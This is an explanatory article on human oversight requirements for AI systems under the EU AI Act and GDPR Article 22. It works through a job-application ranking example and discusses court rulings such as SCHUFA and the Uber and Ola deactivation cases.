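# Human oversight requirements in the EU AI Act and comparable national laws

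## Background and basic terms

Human oversight requirements are legal rules under which a person must supervise an artificial intelligence (AI) system, take part in the decisions it informs, or review those decisions afterwards. The best-known example is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the general law on AI that the European Union adopted in 2024. The United Kingdom, South Korea, Canada and the United States have similar rules, though they differ on when the person must act and for what purpose.

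Suppose an employer buys software that scores several hundred job applications and ranks the applicants from best fit to worst. A recruiter works from the list but is free to reorder or ignore it. In the EU this software will still count as a high-risk AI system, the class that the Act regulates most strictly short of a ban. The European Commission's *Employment* page, a set of worked examples for people applying the Act, classes an almost identical tool as high-risk because the scores remain "a primary input for decision-making".

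Under the Act, the recruiter's job is roughly to know what the software does well and badly, notice when its results look wrong, avoid deferring automatically to its ranking, and override or stop it when necessary. But the Act does not place a legal duty on the recruiter personally to do any of this. Article 14 requires the software's maker to design it so that a person can do these things, and Article 26 requires the employer to assign someone with the competence, training, authority and support to do them. The Act leaves the two firms, mostly the employer, to decide how many applications the recruiter should open, whether to look at the people at the bottom of the list, how long to spend on each application, and who checks the recruiter's work.

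### Terms

*Human oversight*, the Act's term, is the supervision of an AI system in use by people who can understand, monitor, override and stop it. A recruiter who monitors the results of hiring software over several weeks, and can switch it off, is overseeing it. *Human involvement* is a person's part in taking a particular decision, such as choosing whom to interview from the software's list. Data protection laws use this idea to separate automated decisions from human ones. *Human review* is a person's reconsideration of a decision that already stands, often at the request of someone it affects, as when a rejected applicant complains and a manager reopens the file. One person may well do all three. Laws give that person various titles, and *overseer* is a convenient common name for them.

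People in the field also distinguish a human *in the loop*, who must act before each decision takes effect, from a human *on the loop*, who watches a process that runs by itself and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the difference causally. The process produces no decision unless the person in the loop acts, while the person on the loop can redirect a process that would otherwise continue. They place software that acts once a person approves in the first category, and software that acts unless a person vetoes within a set time in the second. On an older, influential scale of automation, these two arrangements were neighbouring steps.

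The label also depends on which decision is being described. If recruiting software needs the recruiter's click to invite a candidate but sends rejections automatically each evening, the recruiter is in the loop for invitations and on the loop for rejections.

Baum and Laux hold that oversight, strictly speaking, is always done on the loop, because a person whose approval the process requires is part of what is being overseen. The Act does not fully fit that usage. For remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces), it generally forbids deployers to act on a match until two people have confirmed it, which makes human approval a required step in the process. Their practical point still holds, since a recruiter who approves every name without looking is in the loop but oversees nothing. They also see a conflict in asking one person both to run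 a process and to oversee it, which an organisation can reduce by having someone independent examine the overall pattern of results.

The particular risk for the recruiter is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Regulators guard against empty supervision partly by describing the oversight they want as "meaningful" or "effective". *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, defines both terms. Oversight is "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions and is more than a formality. It is "effective" when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. Both definitions depend on results, so a recruiter who reads every file carefully but never improves on the ranking would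 meet neither.

The *structure of oversight* covers who oversees a system, how many people do so, at what point they do it, what share of cases they review, how much time and independence they have, and how their performance is checked. For example, two employers can both truthfully claim that a person oversees their software for ranking job applications, even if one gives a single recruiter an afternoon to review four hundred applications and the other has two people score a random sample without seeing the ranking.

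### The EU AI Act in outline

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. The first applies if the system is a product such as a medical device or a toy, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires a third-party assessment of that product. The second applies if the system's use is listed in *Annex III* of the Act, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, employment and the courts. The employment uses include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates.

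Some software in these areas is not classed as high-risk because its role is too minor. The Commission's examples include a tool that only schedules interviews and one that only confirms an applicant's professional accreditation. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement in a decision does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk. The law blog Data Protection Report, in *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), interprets this to mean that there is no human-in-the-loop exemption. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems* that human involvement makes no difference because it cannot change the system's intended purpose or area of use.

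To judge whether a system is exempt from the high-risk category, the Commission looks at how far the system's output steers the decision. A system that profiles people is never exempt. The Commission classes background-check software as high-risk, for example, when its risk scores heavily influence which applicants advance, even if human review is formally part of the process. It also classes a ride-hailing platform's system as high-risk when humans formally oversee drivers' pay but appeals rarely change what the algorithm has set.

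The Act places its duties mainly on two actors. The *provider* builds the system, or commissions someone else to build it, and then markets it or brings it into use under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system under its own authority in the course of professional activity. In the recruiting case, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that puts its own brand on another company's high-risk system may take on the provider's duties as well.

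The Act sets out what a system must allow its overseers to do but leaves much of how to achieve this to other documents. European standards bodies write technical standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a *harmonised standard*, a provider that follows it has a legal presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers. Commission guidelines carry less weight because they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission must still issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements, including those on oversight, and, under the Act's current text, on the duties of deployers.

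### When the duties apply

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its rules taking effect in stages. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Its preamble cites delays in preparing standards and other guidance and in setting up national authorities. The oversight duties of Articles 14 and 26 therefore do not yet bind any provider or deployer.

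The Commission had wanted to tie the start of the duties to the readiness of these supports. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final text sets fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin on time even if the standards are late again, unless legislators intervene again. Machinery is treated separately, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

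Many high-risk systems will remain exempt even after those dates, because the Act applies to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the Omnibus's preamble, if a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model before the deadline, later units of the same design are also exempt. An employer could therefore keep using ranking software that went on the market in early 2027 without having to meet the Act's oversight duties, as long as the design stays the same. Because software is revised often, how long the exemption lasts will depend on what counts as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

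Other parts of the Act already apply. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), most transparency duties kept their date of 2 August 2026. A general duty on AI literacy has applied since February 2025, but the Omnibus softened it. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

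### From the 1995 Directive to the 2024 Act

Legislators worried about people deferring to machines long before they wrote laws on AI. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, traces the first rules on this to a French data protection statute of 1978, which only a few countries copied over the next two decades. When the Commission proposed a European version in 1990, it argued that people should have a part in important decisions about themselves, and that institutions denied them that part by judging them on their "data shadow" alone. It also feared that the computer's answer would have "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and that officials would therefore give it too much weight and abdicate their own responsibility, a tendency now called automation bias.

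Article 15 of the Data Protection Directive (European Union, 1995) required member states to give everyone a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The right covered decisions that had legal or other significant effects and rested on an evaluation of personal aspects, such as performance at work or creditworthiness. It had exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. The Directive mentioned arrangements for the person to put their point of view as a possible safeguard in contract cases, but did not specify that a human had to hear it.

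The word "solely" caused most of the difficulty. A strict reading would have left the article covering nothing, since people write every program. Bygrave argued for a looser reading, in which a decision is solely automated when nobody exercises real influence on its outcome, even if it is issued in an official's name. He was less hopeful about what the right would achieve, because someone who invoked it could make the organisation review its criteria critically but could not make it change them.

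The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016, which replaced the Directive, kept the rule in Article 22 (*Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*) and added an express right to obtain human intervention in certain cases.

In April 2019, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission had appointed, published its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* after receiving more than 500 comments on a first draft. The first of its seven requirements is human agency and oversight. The group named three ways to secure oversight: a human in the loop, a human on the loop, and a human "in command", who decides whether and how to use the system. A month later, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted AI principles that called for safeguards such as a capacity for "human determination". A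 2024 revision changed that phrase to "human agency and oversight".

Both documents were voluntary. They shifted attention from the single decision about a single person to the running system and the people who watch it. The AI Act, whose preamble refers to the 2019 guidelines, turned that broader idea into law. Baum and Laux argue that Article 22 of the GDPR, as worded, is concerned with whether a human was present in the decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act is concerned with whether a human was effective as an overseer.

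### Three legal roles for the human

The AI Act makes human oversight a duty. The provider must make oversight possible and the deployer must arrange it, whether or not any applicant asks for it. In the recruiting case, the employer will break the law if it does not assign a suitable person to oversee the system.

Whether GDPR Article 22 applies to a decision depends partly on human involvement. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), in its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), says that meaningful human intervention takes a decision out of the article's scope. Article 22 therefore applies when a recruiter only forwards an automated ranking of applicants and the effect on the applicant is serious enough, but not when the recruiter weighs the applications and decides.

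A person affected by an automated decision may also have a right to human intervention. Article 22 of the GDPR usually grants this right where it permits a solely automated decision. The article therefore refers to human involvement both to define which decisions it covers and to provide a remedy for those decisions.

These roles give an employer different reasons to have a recruiter review the software's ranking. Under the AI Act, a capable recruiter helps the employer meet an obligation it already has. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the recruiter's involvement removes obligations, so the employer has an incentive to overstate that involvement. A right to human intervention requires little of the employer until somebody uses it, and few applicants will use it unless they know that software ranked them, which Article 26 of the AI Act will require employers to tell them.

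## What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act requires providers of hiring software to build and describe it with human oversight in mind before selling it. A few qualifying words determine how much Article 14 requires of providers and Article 26 requires of employers.

### Designing a system that people can oversee

In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 14(1) requires the system to be designed, including with suitable interface tools, so that natural persons can "effectively" oversee it for as long as it is in use. "Natural persons" are human beings, so a second AI system that monitors the first may help but cannot satisfy the requirement by itself. Because the paragraph requires only that effective oversight be possible, software that ranks job applicants complies if a competent recruiter could oversee it well, even if the recruiter assigned to oversee it does so badly.

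The word "effectively" sets the most demanding requirement in the article. It presumably excludes software that gives the recruiter an override button but no way to tell when to press it. It is unclear how much more is required, because the Act neither defines the word nor ties it to a measure, such as the share of bad rankings that a recruiter should be able to catch. A harmonised standard could supply a measure, but only one standard for high-risk systems had been published by October 2026, and it covers quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service last updated that month.

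Under the second paragraph, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This applies in particular to risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy.

The same paragraph covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as correct use. The Act defines this as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the whole Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke). For example, the software company might describe its ranking as a guide to which applications to read first, but a busy recruiter may well reject everyone below fiftieth place without reading their applications. The company can predict this, so its oversight measures should address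 it.

Under the third paragraph, these measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, such as a screen that hides the score until the recruiter has noted a first impression. It can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second recruiter read a sample of the rejected applications. The provider may use either type or both.

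The phrase "when technically feasible" qualifies only the built-in measures. A provider that finds a safeguard too hard to build can therefore instruct its customers to carry out the task instead, and Article 14 does not rank built-in measures above those left to customers. The provider also makes the first judgement on what is feasible and commensurate. According to Data Protection Report, the provider must assess the system's conformity with the Act, or have an outside body do so, before the system goes on the market.

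### What overseers must be able to do

The fourth paragraph is the most detailed. The provider must supply the system in such a way that its overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially if the system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions;
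- interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available;
- decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

For the recruiter, this might mean knowing that the software handles foreign qualifications poorly, noticing if it suddenly starts to favour one university, and understanding whether a score of 80 is a probability or only a position in the list. The recruiter would also need to be able to move a candidate up the ranking, or to switch the software off and work from the unsorted applications.

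Article 14(4) requires the provider to enable a person to override the system, but it does not require anyone to do so. A recruiter who accepts the software's ranking for all four hundred applicants breaks no rule in Article 14, and the provider still complies as long as the recruiter had a real opportunity to override the ranking. An authority can check much of the provider's compliance by examining the product and its documents, but this will reveal little about how applicants fare.

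The five abilities also differ in strength. The power to override applies "in any particular situation", so a provider could not easily defend software that lets a recruiter change some rankings but locks others. For automation bias, the provider need only enable the overseer to "remain aware" of the tendency. A provider could argue that an on-screen warning is enough, since a person can be aware of a bias and still give in to it. The best reply is that the first paragraph still requires oversight to be effective, and a warning that changes nothing does not meet that requirement.

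"As appropriate and proportionate" can be read in two ways. Under the stricter reading, every high-risk system must support all five abilities, and proportionality affects only how elaborate the support must be. Under the looser reading, a provider may leave out an ability that makes no sense for its product. For example, a stop button is very important on a surgical robot but has little use in software that produces one list and then finishes. The looser reading fits the word "appropriate" better, but it also gives providers more room to treat an ability as inappropriate because supporting it is inconvenient.

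Article 14 is more specific about what can go wrong than most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) divides Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements. Four raters sorted these by whether each addresses a risk specific to AI, prescribes a process, or requires a document. Only 27 of the 87 directly address an AI-specific risk, but 8 of the 12 in Article 14 do, including those on automation bias and on the lack of a means to intervene in or stop the system. The other four prescribe processes. The raters were AI engineers and researchers from a single institution, and they agreed least often about which requirements address AI-specific risks, so the exact counts are less reliable than the general pattern.

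None of the twelve requirements is mainly about documentation. For instance, Article 14 does not require anyone to record how often overseers depart from the system's output or whether they are right to do so.

### Two people for a biometric match

Unlike the rest of Article 14, the fifth paragraph sets a minimum number of people, and it applies to remote biometric identification. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must have "separately verified and confirmed" a match before the deployer acts on it. The provider's oversight measures must ensure this, so the duty affects the product as well as the deployer.

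The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification define remote biometric identification narrowly. A system qualifies only if it identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. A border gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph only verifies identity, so the two-person rule does not apply. If the gate also compares the face with a criminal database, it performs remote biometric identification. Software that searches station cameras for a fugitive's way of walking uses biometric data, but software that follows a red scarf through a crowd does not.

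*Recital 73*, a passage of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies the stricter rule by the serious consequences a wrong match can have for the person concerned. To limit the burden, it allows the two people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator, and it could be enough for the system to log their separate checks automatically. "Separately" suggests that each person should examine the match independently, but neither the article nor the recital requires the second person to be unaware of the first person's conclusion.

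The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A police force cannot exempt itself, because the exemption has to come from law. But the exception covers several of the most obvious uses of the technology, and some of the uses where an error would do the most damage.

Where a legislature lifts the rule for the police, other safeguards in the Act still apply. Under Article 5, police who use live identification in public places generally need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, and no decision with adverse legal effects on a person may be based solely on the system's output. Article 26 contains a similar ban for searches of recorded footage. It also requires authorisation within 48 hours when police search for a suspect or convicted person, unless they are trying to make an initial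 identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. These safeguards apply only to law enforcement, so they do not protect someone whom an asylum office misidentifies.

### Instructions as the link between provider and deployer

The employer did not build the ranking software and may know little about how it works. Article 13 therefore requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret and use its output, and to supply instructions for use. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and the known or foreseeable circumstances in which it may create risks. They must also describe the oversight measures under Article 14, including any technical measures that help deployers interpret the output. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists everything the instructions must contain.

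Some of the entries most useful to an overseer come with qualifiers. For example, the provider has to report the system's performance on particular groups of people only "when appropriate". A recruiter who does not know that the software scores applicants with career breaks less reliably has little reason to look more closely at those applicants. The instructions must also be comprehensible to "deployers", meaning the organisation using the system, but Article 13 does not ensure that they reach the recruiter.

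Article 26 obliges the deployer to follow these instructions. If the software company writes that a second person must read every rejected application, the employer must arrange for that, whereas an instruction that "a qualified person should review the results" requires far less. The provider thus decides much of what its customers' legal duty involves in practice. It has a commercial reason to require little, since software that needs two recruiters costs more to run than software that needs one. But if its instructions are inadequate for effective oversight, the provider itself may be in breach of Article 14.

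Recital 73 goes further than the articles on what providers should supply. It says that, where appropriate, systems should have built-in operational constraints that they cannot override and should respond to the human operator. It also calls it "essential, as appropriate" to include mechanisms that guide overseers on whether, when and how to intervene. Article 14 includes the power to intervene but does not expressly require guidance on when to use it. A recital helps courts interpret an article but cannot create a duty by itself. Still, a provider whose software gives the recruiter no indication of which rankings are doubtful would find it hard to reconcile that design with the recital.

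### What the deployer must do

Article 26, in the version that the European Commission reproduces, requires deployers to assign oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It does not qualify this requirement with "as appropriate". An employer that assigns oversight to an intern who has no authority to change the software's ranking has failed to comply, however good the software is. The article does not specify how much competence, training, authority or support is necessary. The plural "people" probably does not mean that more than one person is required, since the legislators wrote "at least two" when they meant two.

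The next paragraph of the article limits the effect of this duty by leaving the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities when it implements the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. The employer can therefore choose the number of recruiters, their working hours and their place in the company, but it cannot ignore the provider's measures. Where the provider has indicated nothing about staffing or time, the employer's choice is close to unlimited.

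Other law can narrow that choice. Article 26 leaves the deployer's duties under other EU and national laws intact. Article 2 allows member states to keep or adopt rules that better protect workers when employers use AI, and to encourage or permit collective agreements that do the same. A member state could, for example, require a manager to speak to an employee before acting on an automated performance score.

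Deployers must also monitor the system in operation, on the basis of the instructions. If an employer has "reason to consider" that using the software as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. This comes closest to a duty to intervene, but it applies to the organisation rather than the recruiter. It also concerns the system as a whole, so a single unfair ranking would not normally trigger it. The duty depends on the employer noticing a possible risk, which is unlikely if its recruiter approves every list unread.

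Deployers must report serious incidents faster. The Act's definition includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so an employer that discovers its software has been discriminating against older applicants may have to inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent they control them. Banks and other financial institutions with their own governance rules under EU law fulfil the monitoring duty by following those rules.

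Some deployers must also put their oversight arrangements in writing. Article 27 requires them to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use many high-risk systems. It applies mainly to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the assessment must cover the deployer's human oversight measures under the system's instructions, and its plans for governance and complaints if a risk materialises. The deployer normally sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. A city council that ranks job applicants with AI would have to complete the assessment, but an ordinary private employer using the same software would not.

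### AI literacy after the 2026 amendment

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Until July 2026, providers and deployers had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who work with AI. The Omnibus weakened this to a duty to support AI literacy. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had proposed to drop the duty on companies, but the European Parliament kept it in this weaker form.

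The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal network regulator, says in its guidance page *AI literacy* that companies do not need standardised training, an external certificate, an AI officer or regular advance checks by the authorities. It still advises them to keep records of what they have done, because it thinks a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if harm follows.

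The amendment should not lower the standard for people who oversee high-risk systems. It says that companies need not guarantee anyone a specific level of literacy, but this applies to "this obligation", meaning the one in Article 4. Article 26 separately requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system have the necessary competence and training, and a general course offered to all staff would not satisfy it. However, Article 26 does not yet apply, and until December 2027 only the weaker duty in Article 4 covers a recruiter who oversees ranking software.

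### Penalties

The Act's fines apply to companies and public bodies, not to the individual overseer. myctrl.tools' *Art. 13 Transparency and Information to Deployers*, a compliance catalogue, puts the maximum fine for breaching Article 13 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Article 99 sets the same maximum for providers whose systems do not meet Article 14 and for deployers that breach Article 26. For most companies, the higher amount applies.

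Fines for small and medium-sized enterprises are capped at the lower amount, and Cuatrecasas reports that the Omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps", companies somewhat above that size. A small mid-cap employer with a turnover of €100 million therefore risks a fine of at most €3 million. National authorities will handle most cases, but the Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility, with some exceptions, where one company or group develops both a general-purpose AI model and the system based on it.

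An authority can prove some breaches much more easily than others. It can quickly establish that software has no override function, or that an employer never assigned anyone to oversee it. To show that oversight was possible but not "effective", or that a recruiter's training fell short of what was "necessary", it needs a standard for how much is enough, and the Act does not set one.

### Human involvement and the exemptions

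Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a provider cannot avoid these duties by leaving the final decision to a person. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 June, and the Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026, so the details could still change.

Human involvement can affect whether a system is classified as high-risk only when the provider claims an exemption under Article 6(3) because the system's task is minor. Even then, the type and degree of involvement count only as evidence of what the system itself does. The Commission says a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

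Article 6(3) exempts four kinds of task, and the draft interprets each narrowly. A *narrow procedural task* includes sorting school applications by the grade applied for, but not scoring or ranking them, or even labelling documents as more or less useful. A *preparatory task* comes before the actual assessment. Software can qualify if it finds the relevant legal provisions for an official, but not if it recommends how to decide the case. In recruitment, according to Data Protection Report, software that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications may be exempt, but software that generates the qualifications itself from a general description of the job is not performing a narrow procedural task.

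The other two exemptions require a person to finish the work before the system begins. A system may *improve the result* of a completed human activity, such as by flagging contradictions in a finished report, but may not substantially change that result. It may also *detect patterns* in past decisions or deviations from those patterns, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading. Under this last exemption, the system may have some influence on a completed assessment, but only with "proper human review".

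Under the European Commission's draft, a "proper" review must be meaningful and comprehensive, and the reviewer must consider the system's result together with the elements that went into the original assessment. The system should flag each discrepancy and supply information about it. This describes the reviewer's work more closely than anything in Article 14, although it applies only to systems exempt from that article. A provider relying on the exemption must make such review part of the system's intended use, so here human involvement does help keep a system out of the high-risk class.

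A system that profiles people cannot qualify for any of the four exemptions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work or reliability. Software that scores job applicants by their likely performance does this, so it remains high-risk however carefully the recruiter works. The rule can also apply to tools that review human decisions. In one of the Commission's examples, a system that looks for deviations in past hiring decisions loses its exemption because it also profiles the recruiters who made them, by evaluating their personal characteristics.

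Providers decide whether an exemption applies. They must document their reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. They cannot obtain an exemption by dividing one system into parts that each seem harmless, because the draft treats components that jointly influence a decision as a single system, including those of AI agents that work together. An authority that disagrees with a provider's assessment can order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid them. While an exemption stands, Articles 14 and 26 do not apply, so the Act does not require the deployer to assign anyone to oversee the system.

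## Laws that apply only when no human is meaningfully involved

When an employer uses software to rank job applicants, the AI Act covers the software even if a recruiter takes part in the decision, but the main data protection rules on automated decisions may no longer apply to that decision.

Under the GDPR, if the employer with four hundred applications lets software reject the lowest-ranked three hundred and nobody reads them, it needs a specific legal ground for automating the decision, must give applicants information about the logic behind it, and must usually let them take their case to a person. If a recruiter weighs each application before deciding, those duties don't apply, although the rest of the GDPR still does. Weighing four hundred applications at five minutes each takes about 33 hours, so the employer may be tempted to have the recruiter scroll down the list and click "confirm"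 instead, which takes ten minutes. If those clicks counted as human involvement, the employer would avoid the same duties as a firm whose recruiter weighs every application, with very little of the work.

The rejected applicants would be worse off than if the decision had been openly automated, because they would lose the right to contest it before a person and would probably never learn how little the recruiter had done. Regulators and courts have responded by examining what the person actually contributed, so many disputes depend on what the organisation can prove its staff did.

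### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit has a legal effect (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Similarly significant effects are harder to define, but the GDPR's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention. Software that rejects job applicants by itself closely matches the second example.

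The article permits such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When relying on contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, the organisation also needs explicit consent or a ground of substantial public interest. An employer with fifty thousand applications might argue that it could not fill the post without automation, but one with four hundred would find that difficult to argue and so has more reason to involve a human in the decision.

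Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a "right" not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data protection authorities that the European Data Protection Board later replaced, interpreted the article as a prohibition, which binds employers even if nobody complains. If it were only a right, employers could automate these decisions freely until an applicant objected.

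The European Commission has tried to change that reading. In November 2025, in a data law proposal separate from the AI omnibus, it suggested rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which organisations may take solely automated decisions. The change would also let them rely on the contract ground even if a person could have taken the decision, which would help the employer with four hundred applications. According to Rijo, the original wording was still the law in mid-October 2026.

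The Working Party's guidelines, which the Board endorsed in 2018, also set the standard that later cases applied. Human involvement has to be meaningful, and a reviewer who routinely approves every score does not take the decision outside Article 22. According to Metikoš's Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), the guidelines also require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. An employer can document authority and competence in advance with a job description and a training certificate, but it needs evidence from individual cases to show that the recruiter used them.

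### SCHUFA: when a score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company whose scores estimate how likely people are to meet their payments, and lenders and landlords use them. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) recounts how a person with a negative score asked the company in 2018 for more information about it. SCHUFA explained only the basic workings of its system and withheld the rest as a trade secret. The applicant complained to the data protection authority without success, then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. In October 2021 that court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether credit scoring was itself an automated decision under Article 22.

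The difficulty was that SCHUFA calculated the score but the lender refused the loan, and one of the lender's employees might have signed the refusal. SCHUFA could therefore argue that it had made no decision, and the lender could argue that a person had made the decision.

In his March 2023 opinion, delivered before the Court ruled, Advocate General Pikamäe separated the process into three stages: profiling the applicant, producing the score, and deciding on the loan. He placed the decision at the second stage. Biber reports that he reasoned that the score tends to predetermine what the lender does, so the lender's step is purely formal. Pikamäe also found the effects serious enough for Article 22, because a refused applicant loses both a possible contract and the money it would have provided.

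On 7 December 2023, according to Rijo, the Court held that a credit agency's score can be an automated decision if the bank or landlord that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The ruling brought credit agencies, as well as the lenders they supply, within Article 22.

The ruling makes it much harder to avoid Article 22 by placing an employee at the end of the process. If the Court had looked only at the lender, a loan officer's signature might have taken the arrangement outside the article, even if the officer had never departed from a score. The "draws strongly" test depends instead on how far the lender follows the score in practice. Although the case concerned credit, the same reasoning could apply to a firm that rates job candidates and sells the ratings to employers who almost always follow them.

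The test is still imprecise because no threshold defines "strongly". A lender that refuses 99% of applicants with low scores presumably draws strongly on the scores, but one that refuses 70% may be giving real weight to other information. A refused applicant will seldom know the lender's refusal rate. The test is also awkward for the agency, whose legal position now depends on how its customers use its scores.

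A score can also lead to an investigation instead of a refusal. In 2020 the district court in The Hague considered SyRI, a Dutch government system that linked data from several agencies to flag people for possible fraud. The court accepted that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life. But it did not decide whether the report was an automated decision, because it found that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in any case. In advice from October 2024, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024) accepted this kind of automated selection without specific legislation, provided that the agency first examines and addresses the risk of discrimination and that a person then meaningfully assesses the selected cases. An investigator who assumes that everyone on the list is guilty would not meet the second condition.

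The Court of Justice returned to credit scoring on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, and ruled on how much a company must disclose about a solely automated decision. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it believes this would reveal a trade secret, it must put the matter to the competent authority or court rather than refuse to answer. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information. These duties give companies more reason to keep their decisions outside Article 22.

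### Uber and Ola: when the review is symbolic

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one case, four drivers, three in the United Kingdom and one in Portugal, had lost their Uber accounts over alleged fraud. The other two cases concerned access to data, and the one against Uber involved six British drivers, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights*.

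In the fraud case, Uber said that people had made the decisions. Its software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and two members of a risk team then had to decide. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, internal protocols required the team to analyse other facts and circumstances as well as the software's output. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* adds that both employees had to agree before they could deactivate an account. The district court accepted this explanation in 2021 and found meaningful human intervention.

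The appeal court disagreed for three of the four drivers. It did not object to the procedure as Uber described it, but found that Uber had not shown how the risk team's work had influenced these decisions. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary, notes that the team worked from Kraków and that nobody had spoken to the drivers. The court found no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, and spoken to them before deciding. It concluded that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", a phrase quoted from the judgment by Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers. The court therefore held that the three deactivations were solely automated and that Uber had infringed Article 22.

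The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation, and the court thought this made real human intervention sufficiently plausible. The company and the type of accusation were the same, so the different outcome seems to rest on the interview. The judgment does not require an interview in every case, but an interview creates a record and gives the reviewer information that the software did not have.

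Uber had two reviewers, a written protocol and a rule of unanimity, which is more than many employers could offer for their recruitment, but these described only what reviewers were supposed to do. An employer in the same position would need to show what its recruiter did, by producing the recruiter's notes on particular applicants or cases in which the recruiter had overruled the ranking. The number of reviewers carried little weight by itself, whereas the AI Act's rule on biometric matches depends on there being two.

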